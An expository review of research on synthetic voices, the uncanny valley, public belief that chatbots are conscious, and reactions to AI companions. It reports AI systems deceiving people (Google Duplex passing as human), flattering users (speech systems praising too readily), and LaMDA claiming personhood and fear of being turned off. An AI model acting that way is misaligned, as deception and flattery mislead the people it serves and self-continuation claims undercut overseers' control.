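Nearly all of the experiments on unease tested how machines look. In May 2018, Google Duplex, a program that phones businesses to make bookings, caused an outcry because of how it sounded. The audience at Google's developer conference cheered after hearing it arrange a haircut and call a restaurant, with "ums" and "hmms" like a person's. The salon receptionist apparently had no idea that the caller was a machine.

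Critics objected mainly to the deception. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" in a post quoted by Fortune (2018), and complained that Google had added the hesitations to fool the person on the line. Bloomberg News' *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018) also mentions a "creepy factor", but the people who felt it already knew the caller was a machine. Mori's prosthetic hand becomes eerie when someone shakes it and discovers that it is artificial, whereas the receptionist took the booking without making any such discovery during the call.

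One proposed remedy was to give Duplex an obviously robotic voice. Scott Huffman, an executive on the Google Assistant team, told Bloomberg News that people would probably hang up. A few months later, according to Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*, test calls began by announcing that the caller was the Google Assistant, but Google kept the "ums". Huffman said that the company had tried a digital-sounding voice and that many people had hung up or hadn't finished the booking. This may be true, but it is a company's account of its own product. It also doesn't show that people found the voice eerie, since they hang up on recorded sales calls simply because those are annoying.

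### What makes a voice sound alive

A voice can sound artificial in several ways. Its timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and loudness, may be metallic. Its intonation, the rise and fall of pitch, may be flat or stress the wrong word. For example, "the clinic opens at nine" should be stressed on "nine" if the caller asked whether it opens at eight, but on "clinic" if the caller asked about the pharmacy. Software that converts one sentence at a time into speech can't determine which word to stress.

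Pauses and breaths suggest that a voice comes from a body. In *The Human Takes It All*, Kühne, Fischer and Zhou (2020) played listeners one human voice and two synthetic ones and asked them to explain their ratings. People who thought a voice sounded natural often mentioned hearing the speaker breathe in, open her mouth before the next sentence, or speak from some distance away from the microphone. One listener compared hearing a synthetic voice to being addressed by a toaster, and another said a synthetic voice "sounded like one long word".

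Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, explain that the program said "hmm" and "uh" to cover joins between pieces of speech and to fill gaps while it was still processing, and that users found conversations with these sounds more natural. Because people expect an instant answer to "hello?", Duplex responded to it with faster, less reliable models and could reply in under a tenth of a second. After a complicated sentence, it sometimes sounded more natural if it waited longer than it needed to. Duplex still lacked the sounds, such as "mm-hm", that listeners make while somebody else is talking. Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex’s Chatter Is Not Quite Human* points out that these must come at exactly the right moment or the conversation becomes awkward.

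### More human and less eerie

Kühne and colleagues expected to find an uncanny valley for voices. They recruited 95 adults and analysed the answers of 88. Participants heard a woman's voice and two synthetic ones, IBM's Watson and the voice of Sophia, a humanlike robot by Hanson Robotics. All three voices spoke the same five lines from Sophia's interviews, including one about wanting a good job as a first step towards taking over the world. Participants rated each voice and its speaker from 1 to 7.

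| Average rating | Sophia | Watson | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human likeness of the voice | 3.00 | 2.72 | 6.51 |
| Pleasantness of the voice | 3.26 | 3.46 | 5.79 |
| Liking for the voice | 3.02 | 3.16 | 5.58 |
| Eeriness of the speaker | 3.79 | 3.77 | 1.89 |

Kühne and colleagues found that people who thought a synthetic voice sounded more human found its speaker less eerie. Each extra point of human likeness was associated with a drop in eeriness of about 0.64 points for Sophia and 0.66 for Watson. People also rated the voices of more humanlike speakers as more likeable, but after accounting for the other ratings, this link held only for Sophia.

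The results are weaker evidence against a valley than they look. The slopes come from different listeners judging the same voice, so they could arise because people who like Watson rate it highly on everything. Comparing different voices would be more informative, but none scored between about 3 and 6.5 for human-likeness, where Mori would have put the dip. Only 20 of the original 95 participants were native English speakers, and the others rated the synthetic voices more favourably.

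Other studies do suggest that the relationship is simple. *Robot Voices in Daily Life* describes one in which 25 listeners rated 13 synthetic male voices, and liking rose consistently with human likeness. Because the voices were all synthetic, though, they may also not have been humanlike enough to reach the dip.

### Voices that do sound eerie

In *Deviation from typical organic voices best explains a vocal uncanny valley*, Diel and Lewis (2024) suspected that earlier researchers had found no valley because they hadn't included voices that might fall into it. They played 50 Cardiff students ordinary human voices, human voices with artificially distorted pitch, 15 synthetic voices and sounds, and 15 voices of people with disorders such as paralysed vocal folds. Nearly all the clips contained the same sentences. The students rated each clip from 0 to 100 for how eerie, strange and humanlike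 it was.

With only the ordinary and synthetic voices, eeriness never rose as the voices became more human. When Diel and Lewis added the distorted and disordered voices, a curve with a valley fitted the ratings better than a straight line.

Both findings can be true because whether a valley appears depends on which voices are compared. Suppose an old robotic voice scores 20 for human likeness and 55 for eeriness, a good synthetic voice scores 70 and 30, and a healthy speaker scores 95 and 10. Eeriness falls steadily as human likeness rises. Adding a speaker with damaged vocal folds who scores 80 and 75 makes eeriness jump between the good synthetic voice and the healthy speaker, even though the first three voices' scores haven't changed.

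The synthetic voices avoided the uncanny valley, probably because engineers build them from recordings of healthy people. Flawed ones tend to sound bored or mechanical, not injured. Diel and Lewis suggest that artificial faces are harder to get right because somebody has to construct them. One of the Watson voices seemed about as humanlike as the real speakers, although listeners called it human only 53 percent of the time when they had to choose.

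This also means that the eeriest natural voices in the experiment belonged to people who were ill. The result is at least as much about how listeners react to patients as about how they react to machines, much like the high eeriness ratings people gave photographs of facial disfigurement.

Diel and Lewis propose, as they do for faces, that departures from ordinary human voices are disturbing because people know those voices extremely well. As this would predict, distortion increased the eeriness of human voices more than that of cats' meows. But the undistorted meows already seemed eerier than the undistorted voices, and the distorted meows and voices were about equally eerie, so the meows may have had less room to become eerier. Difficulty in deciding whether a voice was human did not predict eeriness. Listeners found the disordered voices eerie even though they readily recognised them as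 human.

In a second experiment, 35 students also rated how alive and organic each voice seemed, and whether it had a mind. Distorted voices were eerier than synthetic ones but seemed no more alive and no more likely to have a mind, which counts against the idea that voices disturb people by seeming to have minds. Diel and Lewis think human likeness matters more when a voice seems organic, alive or minded. Their results for organic and alive fit this, but the effect for mind was in the opposite direction. The ratings were also too closely correlated for the experiment to separate them well.

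### Whether listeners can still tell

Voice synthesis has improved a great deal since those experiments. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested two ElevenLabs products in October 2024. One generated new voices that did not copy anyone in particular, and the other cloned real speakers from about four minutes of recordings. British listeners heard single sentences and said whether a person or an AI had produced each one.

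In *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded 28 people talking to nine speech systems, including versions of ChatGPT's and Google's models. They had 397 people listen to these recordings and to conversations between humans. The listeners made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was a person.

| What people heard | Machines judged human | People judged human |
|---|---|---|
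| New AI voices reading a sentence (Lavan and colleagues) | 39% | 72% |
| Cloned voices reading a sentence (Lavan and colleagues) | 70% | 72% |
| AI systems in conversation (Li and colleagues) | 7% to 31%, depending on the system | 87% in English, 70% in Chinese |

A cloned voice can therefore pass for a person when it reads one sentence, but the conversational systems mostly could not. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, stutters and hesitations from all the clips, including the human ones, so their listeners had to rely mainly on timbre and intonation. Judgments also depended on which other voices people heard. In separate groups, listeners called the same human recordings human 81 percent of the time when the other voices were new AI voices, but only 62 percent when they were clones.

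Li and colleagues had other people rate the conversations on 18 qualities to find out what revealed that a speaker was a machine. The systems did almost as well as humans at keeping track of the conversation and making sense. They did badly on rhythm, stress, filler words, breathing and emotion, and they agreed, apologised and praised too readily, for example by calling a speaker's five-day trip to Korea an amazing choice.

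The test may have made the machines harder to detect. Li and colleagues evened out the pauses between speakers and discarded many human conversations with interruptions, because the systems couldn't interrupt naturally, so the judges had fewer clues from timing. But the judges finished by September 2025, and the systems are now more than a year old, so newer ones would probably do better. Listeners may improve too, since the judges most familiar with AI were right 78.8 percent of the time and the least familiar 64.2 percent.

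Developers have been less cautious. In February 2025 the company Sesame published a demonstration under the headline *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice* (Iribe and Kumar, 2025), although the article included the heading "We're not there yet". Sesame's own test supports that heading. Eighty paid listeners compared the company's synthetic speech with human recordings. They had no clear preference when they heard isolated clips, but they consistently preferred the human when they first heard the preceding 90 seconds of conversation and chose the better continuation. This matches the difference between the clone and conversation studies, and the clinic example shows why context matters. Sesame's test and the test by Li and colleagues show how close a voice is to human, but neither measured eeriness, so they don't show whether the voice has crossed the uncanny valley.

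Dessa, a newer model from the payments company Block, listens while it talks, laughs in mid-sentence and murmurs along with the other speaker, which Duplex couldn't do. In October 2026, Block's co-founder Jack Dorsey called it "the most authentic full-duplex speech model ever built", where "full-duplex" means able to speak and listen at once. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, describes it as a research preview with hand-picked demonstrations. These may show the model at its best, but they can't show how often listeners would take it for a person or feel uneasy in an ordinary conversation.

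### Voice and the impression of a mind

People seem to think of a machine as a person more readily when it speaks than when it writes. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which synthetic speech gave a stronger impression of personhood than text, even when users knew the speaker was artificial. It also notes that researchers still know little about how people experience systems that can listen and talk at the same time. The evidence that a more natural voice adds to the impression is mostly indirect. In Diel and Lewis's ratings, for example, voices that sounded more human also seemed more alive and more likely to have a mind, but this is only a correlation, and the voices differed in many other ways.

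In a November 2026 experiment, *What's the Difference?*, people diagnosing themselves got help from an AI with either a humanlike or a machine-like voice. They rated the two voices differently on seven of eight qualities, but the voice had no detectable effect on whether they changed their diagnosis, how confident they were or how long they took. The AI shifted their confidence by about one point on average, and the effects of the two voices differed by only 0.05 points (margin of error −0.33 to 0.24). People can therefore notice that a voice is more human without being more swayed by it, at least when they want information from it.

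A humanlike voice might still affect how willing people are to keep using a device. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (KU News) reports University of Kansas research in which people enjoyed assistants more when their voices had humanlike qualities. Those who enjoyed them more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using them, so greater comfort doesn't always benefit users.

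### Learning that the speaker is a machine

People often like an AI voice as much as a human one until they learn it is AI. *Study: Majority of Radio Listeners Unbothered By AI Voices On-Air* (Coats, 2026) reports a blind test in which 1,326 weekly radio listeners gave human and AI voiceovers nearly identical scores. Their reactions diverged once they learned which voices were AI. According to the headline, most were still unbothered, so disclosure probably put off a minority strongly rather than everyone slightly.

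Listeners can rate AI voices above human ones when they don't know which are which. Lavan and colleagues asked for ratings of trustworthiness before telling listeners that some voices were artificial, and the new AI voices scored 57.9 out of 100 against 53.8 for real people. The AI voices also seemed much more dominant, at 58.1 against 40.4. *Can AI audiobooks narrate better than humans?* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports a study in which people found AI narration more engaging than human narration. This doesn't mean that listeners would choose AI narration if they knew what it was.

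*The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a study of mindfulness exercises, reports that people are more likely to mistake an AI voice for a human one when it is unlabeled. A calm synthetic voice may suit such exercises particularly well, so it could seem more human there than in an argument.

Discomfort after disclosure often has little to do with how the voice sounds. Nickels (2026), in *New research reveals Australians’ concerns about authenticity and trust in Voice AI*, describes a wish for genuine human connection and worry about the jobs of creative workers. Someone could hold both views and still find the voice pleasant. This discomfort is distinct from eeriness, and a better voice won't remove it and could make it worse, since a listener who was completely fooled has more reason to feel cheated than one who suspected something.

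When people are told probably matters too. The radio listeners found out after they had formed an opinion, whereas the businesses in Google's later Duplex tests heard the announcement first. People who know from the start can decide whether to carry on, and they will not be embarrassed later about having been friendly to a machine. Google's decision to announce the machine but keep its natural voice therefore seems sensible. However, the businesses had agreed to take part, so their reactions are a poor guide to how people who had not would respond.

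Croucher argues that the robotic voice used to protect people because they knew at once that nobody was there. That protection worked only against callers who had no better voice or were willing to sound like machines. An announcement that the voice is synthetic has the same weakness, because a fraudster will leave it out. In 2025 an impostor used an AI imitation of Marco Rubio's voice to leave messages for foreign ministers and other officials. The FBI suggests listening for odd tone and word choice, which will help less as voices improve. It also advises families to agree on a secret word, which works no matter how human the caller sounds.

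## Chatbots and the belief that they are conscious, from 2022

Most chatbots are only words on a screen, with no voice, face, body or movement to make them seem alive, yet some people who talk with them conclude that they are conscious. Since a Google engineer publicly drew that conclusion in 2022, researchers have been trying to find out how many people agree with him and what they mean when they call a chatbot conscious.

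### LaMDA

Tiku (2022) wrote about Blake Lemoine in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, published in the Washington Post that June. Lemoine believed LaMDA, Google's system for generating chatbots, was sentient, meaning it could feel. LaMDA was a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce humanlike writing.

According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, Lemoine had transcribed nine conversations between the model and Google researchers and submitted them to the company with an argument that LaMDA was sentient. In one, the chatbot's replies included a discussion of its rights and claims that it was a person and feared being turned off. Google put him on leave for breaking confidentiality, because he had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and had complained about the company to a member of Congress. A spokesperson said there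 was no evidence that the model was sentient and a lot of evidence against it. Kahn (2022) joked in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that the one thing AI researchers could agree on was that Lemoine was wrong. Google had fired him by the end of July.

Lemoine knew that LaMDA was a computer program, just as Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was. Althouse (2022) quotes him from the Post's interview as saying that he would otherwise have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. But he also said, "I know a person when I talk to it," and that it didn't matter whether the person had a brain or a billion lines of code.

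People use much the same test on each other, since nobody can observe another person's experience directly. It works badly on a language model, though, because the model learned from text by people who had feelings and often wrote about them. A model that imitates them well will write fluently about being afraid, whether or not it feels anything.

Knowing how a chatbot works can weaken the impression that it is conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers said in MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023) that if he had met LaMDA or ChatGPT in the 1990s, before anyone knew how such a system might work, he would have thought there was a good chance it was conscious, but that knowing how it worked changed his assessment. That knowledge doesn't settle the matter for everyone. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) reported that the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins suggested in a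 May 2026 opinion piece that Anthropic's chatbot Claude may be conscious.

*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites research in which people saw more experience in a chatbot when its replies had an emotional tone, referred to its own past, or included remarks such as "I might be wrong". A survey described in *AI models as consciousness attributors* found that such self-reflection and emotion mattered more than how much the chatbot seemed to know. The same cue made some respondents more inclined to see consciousness and others less, presumably because some people read "I might be wrong" as self-awareness and others as a disclaimer written by the company.

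### Two thirds, 5 percent or one in six

Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States for a paper published in 2024. Two thirds of them thought tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works. Colombatto said that for most of the public, AI consciousness "is already a reality".

In a study covered by Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, participants read a short description of ChatGPT and rated it from 1 to 100. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, a later study that used the same scale, labels the ends "clearly does not have conscious experiences" and "clearly has conscious experiences". According to Live Science, 67 percent of participants in the first study attributed at least the possibility of consciousness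 to ChatGPT and 33 percent attributed none. Someone who chose 4 because they couldn't be completely sure would count towards the 67 percent, so the figure doesn't show that two thirds of participants believed ChatGPT was conscious.

The middle of the scale is also ambiguous. A person who chooses 30 might mean that there is a 30 percent chance that ChatGPT is conscious, or that it is certainly conscious but to a small degree, as they might say of a snail. Only the second meaning is a belief that ChatGPT is conscious.

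In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults, chosen to represent the country, and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. Their paper, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), reports how likely respondents thought it was that AI systems would have subjective experience, which the survey defined as perceiving and feeling things, such as sounds, pleasure or pain, from a viewpoint of one's own. The table gives the median answers.

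| Chance that an AI system with subjective experience exists | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Never | 25% | 10% |

The average answers for 2024 were much higher than the medians, at 16 percent for the public and 12 percent for the researchers, because a minority in each group thought it quite likely. Answers also varied with how the question was asked. Dreksler and colleagues gave some people probabilities instead of dates, and asked for the year by which the chance would reach each one. The public's median year for a 90 percent chance was 2075, which is hard to reconcile with a 60 percent chance by 2100. People given this version could not answer "never", which may have made their dates earlier. But when Dreksler and colleagues fitted a full forecast to each person's answers, the two versions did not differ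 reliably.

In the newest survey, from November 2026, about 17 percent of 1,344 US adults thought that some existing AIs were sentient, according to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). When the institute, a nonprofit research group, asked 1,232 people the same question in 2021, 18 percent thought so.

The same set of opinions could produce all of these figures. Suppose ten people put the chance that some AI is conscious at 0, 0, 0, 2, 5, 5, 8, 15, 55 and 70 percent, and those above 50 percent say yes when they have to answer yes or no.

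| What a survey reports about the ten | Result | Closest real result |
|---|---|---|
| Share who see any chance | 70% | 67% (Colombatto and Fleming) |
| Median chance | 5% | 5% (Dreksler and colleagues) |
| Average chance | 16% | 16% (Dreksler and colleagues) |
| Share who say yes | 20% | 17% (Sentience Institute) |

The real surveys differ in other ways, so the match doesn't show what the public privately thinks. Colombatto and Fleming asked only about ChatGPT, while the other two surveys asked about AI in general, and a person could deny that ChatGPT feels anything but suspect that some laboratory has a machine that does. "Conscious", "sentient" and "able to have subjective experience" also differ slightly in meaning. But the example does show that the findings don't conflict. Most Americans won't rule out a conscious machine, and a large majority don't think one exists.

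### Five years of chatbots

*AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes the public as increasingly ready to see current AI as conscious, and cites an earlier finding that about 20 percent of US adults thought sentient AI already existed. The 2026 figure of 17 percent doesn't fit with growth. The differences between these shares are within the surveys' margin of error of about three points, so the safest reading is that the share of believers has hardly changed since before ChatGPT.

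In the Sentience Institute's surveys, more people saw AI as having emotions in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the share had fallen back to the 2021 level. People also reported feeling less socially connected to AI. The institute drew a new sample each time, so it can't tell whether individuals changed their minds.

The fall complicates another of Colombatto and Fleming's findings, that people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to see consciousness in it. Colombatto took the results as evidence that conversation alone can make people think a machine has a mind. That may be true, but participants read a description of ChatGPT and didn't talk to it for the study, so this link with use is the only evidence about conversation. People who already sense a mind in ChatGPT could also enjoy it more and so use it more. If use itself produced the impression, the national figures should have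 risen with the enormous growth in use since 2023. News stories explaining how the models work, or a general souring on AI, may have cancelled out the effect, but an effect that disappears so completely from the national figures is probably not very strong.

Dreksler and colleagues found that most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or the author of a complex book. There was no task on the list that a majority of the AI researchers thought required it. The public's belief might have raised the share of people who think chatbots are conscious, since many people now use chatbots for something like therapy, and chatbots can certainly write books. Anyone who held that belief in 2024 has since had to decide that chatbots feel something, that they don't do the job properly, or that the job never needed feelings. The share who think chatbots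 are conscious has stayed stable, which suggests that few people decided that chatbots feel something.

### Machine, tool or companion

Advertisements, news stories and other people describe chatbots in very different ways. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions affect the mental capacities people attribute to chatbots in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video explained how large language models generate text, another explained what they are useful for, and the third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. All three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and account of how the models learn.

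The 470 participants in the final sample then rated, on seven-point scales, how far language models have each of 40 capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. Those who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos changed how much people trusted the models' answers and how they felt about the models overall, but not which mental capacities they thought the models had. The result held up in a second study of 604 people nine months later, in which people who had watched the machine video were also less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

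The companion video described the models as having intentions and the questionnaire asked about intentions, so participants may simply have repeated what they had just heard. The lack of any effect from the machine video is more informative. Most people probably think of a chatbot as a machine or a tool already, so the video gave them no reason to change their view. At the Japanese hotel, guests attributed less feeling to a humanoid receptionist when a message stated outright that robots cannot feel, whereas Chen's machine video explained how a model produces text. Explaining the mechanism apparently lets people keep their existing beliefs.

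### Sentient or autonomous

Stories about AI tend to combine the ability to feel with the ability to act independently. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated the two in four experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks things up.

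The first experiment varied only autonomy. One version of Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals, and when a cool breeze blew through the room, it stopped its calculations to read about wind. The other version stayed off until somebody turned it on. The second experiment varied only sentience: one Corion felt intense pleasure from the breeze, and the other felt nothing. The third and fourth experiments used all four combinations of autonomy and sentience. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, and they rated Corion's mind, how people should treat AIs in general, and how much harm AI might do.

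Reading that Corion was autonomous raised its perceived sentience by about 30 points out of 100, although the text did not mention feelings. Reading that it was sentient raised its perceived autonomy by about 37 points.

The fourth experiment was the largest, with 1,451 people. The effects below, in standard deviations, are rough estimates from its test statistics. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

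| Reaction | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a mind in Corion | 0.71 | 1.97 |
| Wanting people to treat AIs well | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Thinking that fairness applies to AIs | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Expecting AI to do harm | 0.11 | not reliable |
| Wanting bans on advanced AI | not reliable | not reliable |

Participants in this experiment showed clearly more moral concern after reading about a Corion with either capacity than after reading about one with neither. They showed no more concern for AIs when the Corion had both capacities than when it had only one.

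Only autonomy consistently made AI seem more threatening. Sentience raised expected harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the second experiment, but had no reliable effect in the third or fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that readers who learn only that a machine is sentient assume that it is also autonomous, and that this assumption makes it seem threatening. In the last two experiments, readers were told how autonomous Corion was, so they did not have to guess. The explanation fits these results well, although the researchers also mention that the news about AI had changed by the third experiment, after ChatGPT appeared.

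Averaged over all the reactions in the four experiments, sentience had an effect of 0.90 standard deviations and autonomy 0.70. Pauketat and colleagues attribute the difference to what people associate with each word. In a pilot study where people ranked the capacities that make up each idea, autonomy covered a narrow set, such as self-control and making one's own choices. Sentience included emotions and pain, but also free will, self-awareness, humanlike intelligence and life. Calling a machine sentient therefore suggests a whole creature, including much of what people mean by autonomy, while calling it autonomous suggests a machine that doesn't need supervision. Weisman and colleagues had similarly found that people who read that an unseen thing had emotions also thought it could move around by itself.

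The explanation is plausible, but much of the difference between 0.90 and 0.70 comes from one measure, how much of a mind participants saw in Corion. Sentience had a much larger effect than autonomy on this measure, but the scale includes a question about whether Corion has feelings, and participants had just read that it did. The effect of sentience on moral concern was only a little larger than that of autonomy, and in the first two experiments it was slightly smaller. The story about the unfair boss may also have raised everyone's sympathy. It's fair to conclude that sentience changes what people think a machine is much more than autonomy does, but it's doubtful that it also has a much larger effect on how they would treat one.

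Together with Gray and Wegner's 2012 experiment, these results suggest that unease and fear have different sources. Gray and Wegner's readers found a computer eerie if it could feel and hardly at all if it could plan. People who read about Corion expected more harm from AI when it governed itself, and whether it had feelings made no consistent difference. The comparison is loose, because Pauketat and colleagues didn't measure eeriness and asked about harm from AI in general. Still, it makes sense that a machine that enjoys a breeze could be creepy without being dangerous, and that one that turns itself on in the night could be dangerous without being creepy.

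In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59 percent of the public thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14 percent disagreed. The Corion experiments may explain why, since the survey didn't specify whether such systems would be autonomous and respondents could assume that they would be.

In the experiments, reading about a sentient Corion made people more sympathetic to AIs, but moral concern for AIs has fallen among Americans overall. The Sentience Institute found that the share who think sentient AIs would deserve respect fell from 75 percent in 2021 to 64 percent in 2026, and support for welfare standards fell from 59 to 51 percent. In 2026, 69 percent wanted to ban the creation of sentient AI and 85 percent wanted AI to be subservient to humans. Pauketat, who also leads the survey, thinks people are reacting against sentient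 AIs as if they already existed. A story about one mistreated assistant probably affects people less than five years of worrying about what AI will do.

### Saying, imagining and believing

Surveys and experiments rely on what people say they believe. The philosopher Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, points out that people can say "ChatGPT is conscious" in quite different states of mind, and distinguishes ten such states. They differ mainly in how much the person relies on the claim in their own thinking and whether contrary evidence would change their mind. The table merges two kinds of delusion.

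| Attitude | Why someone might call a chatbot conscious | Do they believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | to attract customers | no |
| Conformist affirmation | it seems to be the expected answer | not necessarily |
| Allegiance affirmation | to side with a group, such as fans of a companion app | not necessarily |
| Imaginative affirmation | it makes the conversation more enjoyable, as with a cartoon character | only in imagination |
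| Acceptance | to be on the safe side in case it can suffer | they act on it without judging it true |
| In-between belief | they sincerely think so, but their quick reactions suggest otherwise | partly |
| Unbiased belief | it best explains what they have seen, and they would change their mind | yes |
| Biased belief | they want it to be true and explain away the evidence against it | yes |
| Delusion | nothing can persuade them otherwise, even as their life suffers | yes |

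Peters describes the first three as commitments to saying something. Imagining goes further, because the person treats the sentence as true in their head for a while, as a reader does with a novel. A user can tell a chatbot goodnight, feel a little guilty for being rude to it, and still be sure that it feels nothing.

Under this distinction, most of the two thirds no longer count as believing that ChatGPT is conscious. Someone who rates its consciousness at 4 out of 100 may be admitting uncertainty, which isn't on Peters's list of attitudes. Another may have moved the slider because being asked the question seemed to imply that a sensible person would. Peters's introduction doesn't mention this problem and cites Colombatto and Fleming for the claim that most participants called ChatGPT conscious.

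The median answer of 5 percent in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues is closer to disbelief than to belief. It is also far below the confidence respondents said they would need that an AI had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration. The median threshold was 67 percent among the public and 65 percent among researchers.

The best available estimate of belief is probably the 17 percent who think that some AI is sentient. But some of them may be siding with optimists about technology, and others may hold the view so lightly that a short talk with an engineer would change it. The figure could also be too low. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review which found that people consistently attribute beliefs and goals to systems that they admit have none, so some of those who answer no may deal with a chatbot every day as if it had a mind.

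People's actions can help show what they mean when they call a chatbot conscious. Lemoine hired a lawyer for LaMDA, which is hard to explain if he was using a figure of speech, so he at least accepted that it was sentient and very likely believed it. Dawkins wrote that Claude *may* be conscious, which would put him among Colombatto and Fleming's two thirds on a 100-point scale, but not necessarily among the 17 percent. Peters notes that surveys of AI consciousness have so far relied entirely on what people report, and suggests adding indirect measures, such as the timed sorting task that researchers have used with pictures of robots. Asking "What would change your mind?" would be simpler and could separate a tentative belief from a fixed one, though it couldn't show whether someone was just being polite.

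Peters then asks whether people who believe without good evidence that chatbots are conscious are to blame. The paper borrows the idea of epistemic innocence from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. An irrational belief is epistemically innocent if it significantly helps the person gain or keep knowledge, and if no more rational belief available to them would help as much. Peters thinks that a newcomer to chatbots might qualify. If an expert assured them that nothing was behind such fluent replies, they could find this unintelligible and doubt their own ability to read others, while the false belief lets them carry on and learn. A lonely person who depends on a chatbot might also qualify, if giving up the belief would mean losing the only listener they have. Developers who know better don't qualify, and neither do people who simply find the belief more fun.

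This is a conceptual argument, and Peters has no data on how many users are in each position. The claimed benefits to knowledge are also rather stretched. Peters suggests that feeling understood may help a lonely person keep hold of their own life story by retelling it, but a diary might do as much without any false belief. The argument is more convincing about who else is responsible. If a company designs a chatbot to seem conscious, more of its users will have no realistic way to see it otherwise. Peters's example of strategic pretence is Replika, a companion app whose makers market it as an "empathetic friend" that cares, while its help section says it is not a sentient being.

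## Comfort with AI companions and humanoid robots, 2025 and 2026

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, tested whether an AI companion seems like better company to people who have read that it has a mind.

### A companion with or without a mind

Banks and Li approached passers-by at community fairs, shopping areas, campus centres and a museum. The 46 participants were 32 years old on average. Most used language models at least once a week, but only two regularly talked to an AI companion. Each read a short description of Jackie, a Replika character with both masculine and feminine features, then chatted with it for 15 minutes about anything they liked. Some asked Jackie whether it had a mind or considered itself alive.

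Half of the participants read that Jackie computes its answers from a database and simulates social behaviour without mind or emotion. The others read that Jackie thinks, reflects and offers meaningful social connections based on a "deep mind and emotion". All of them then rated Jackie's potential for two kinds of companionship. Eudaimonic exchange leaves a person feeling inspired or improved, as a talk with a good mentor might. Connective coordination is the feeling of being in step with a partner who is present and cares, which a person might get from an old friend even without learning anything.

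On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, Jackie averaged only 3.29 for eudaimonic exchange and 2.55 for connective coordination. The description made no reliable difference to eudaimonic exchange, but people who had read that Jackie had a mind rated it higher for connective coordination. Banks and Li report a gain of 0.42 points, but a gap that small would not be statistically significant with 46 people. Their test results fit a gap of about 0.84, from roughly 2.1 to 3.0. With either gap, people who had just read about Jackie's deep emotions still mostly doubted that it could be that sort of companion.

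Banks and Li take the gain as evidence that social habit isn't the whole explanation. If people responded to Jackie purely out of habit, as the Stanford group thought people did with computers, what they had read about its mind shouldn't matter. But the description of a minded Jackie also promised meaningful social connections, which is close to what the questionnaire asked about, so some participants may just have repeated what they had read. Many were also unconvinced by the description. At the end, 12 of the 23 who had read it agreed that Jackie was a "warm, empathetic entity", compared with 6 of the 23 who had read that Jackie was mindless, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

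People's existing beliefs about AI also mattered. Before reading about Jackie, participants had rated AI in general at 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. Those who thought AI could feel tended to see more potential for connective coordination in Jackie, and those who thought it could think and plan saw more potential for eudaimonic exchange. This makes sense, since people want sympathy from someone who can feel and advice from someone who can reason. The two companionship ratings were closely correlated, at 0.78, so the separate links concern only the small part in which they differ. Banks and Li also looked for these links after their main test, with data from 38 people. People who are keen on AI in general might also give high ratings to everything.

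Loneliness made almost no difference to the links between perceived mind and companionship. The link between agency and eudaimonic exchange looked stronger among people who felt their lives had meaning, and Banks and Li suggest that companions may therefore do most for people who are already doing well. That suggestion rests on one of eight tests, and the result wasn't statistically significant.

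Jackie's supposed emotions seem to have made people slightly more receptive, whereas Gray and Wegner's readers found a computer with emotions eerie. Jackie's job may explain the difference, since a robot's feelings also bothered people less when it worked as a nurse. But Banks and Li didn't ask about eeriness, so participants could have found a Jackie with a mind both creepier and better company, as students found the android Jules both eerie and warm.

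### Warmth, competence and empathy

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied how a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 wrote, rather than how it was described to people beforehand. The 115 participants, mostly students, each had 18 short exchanges with it about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

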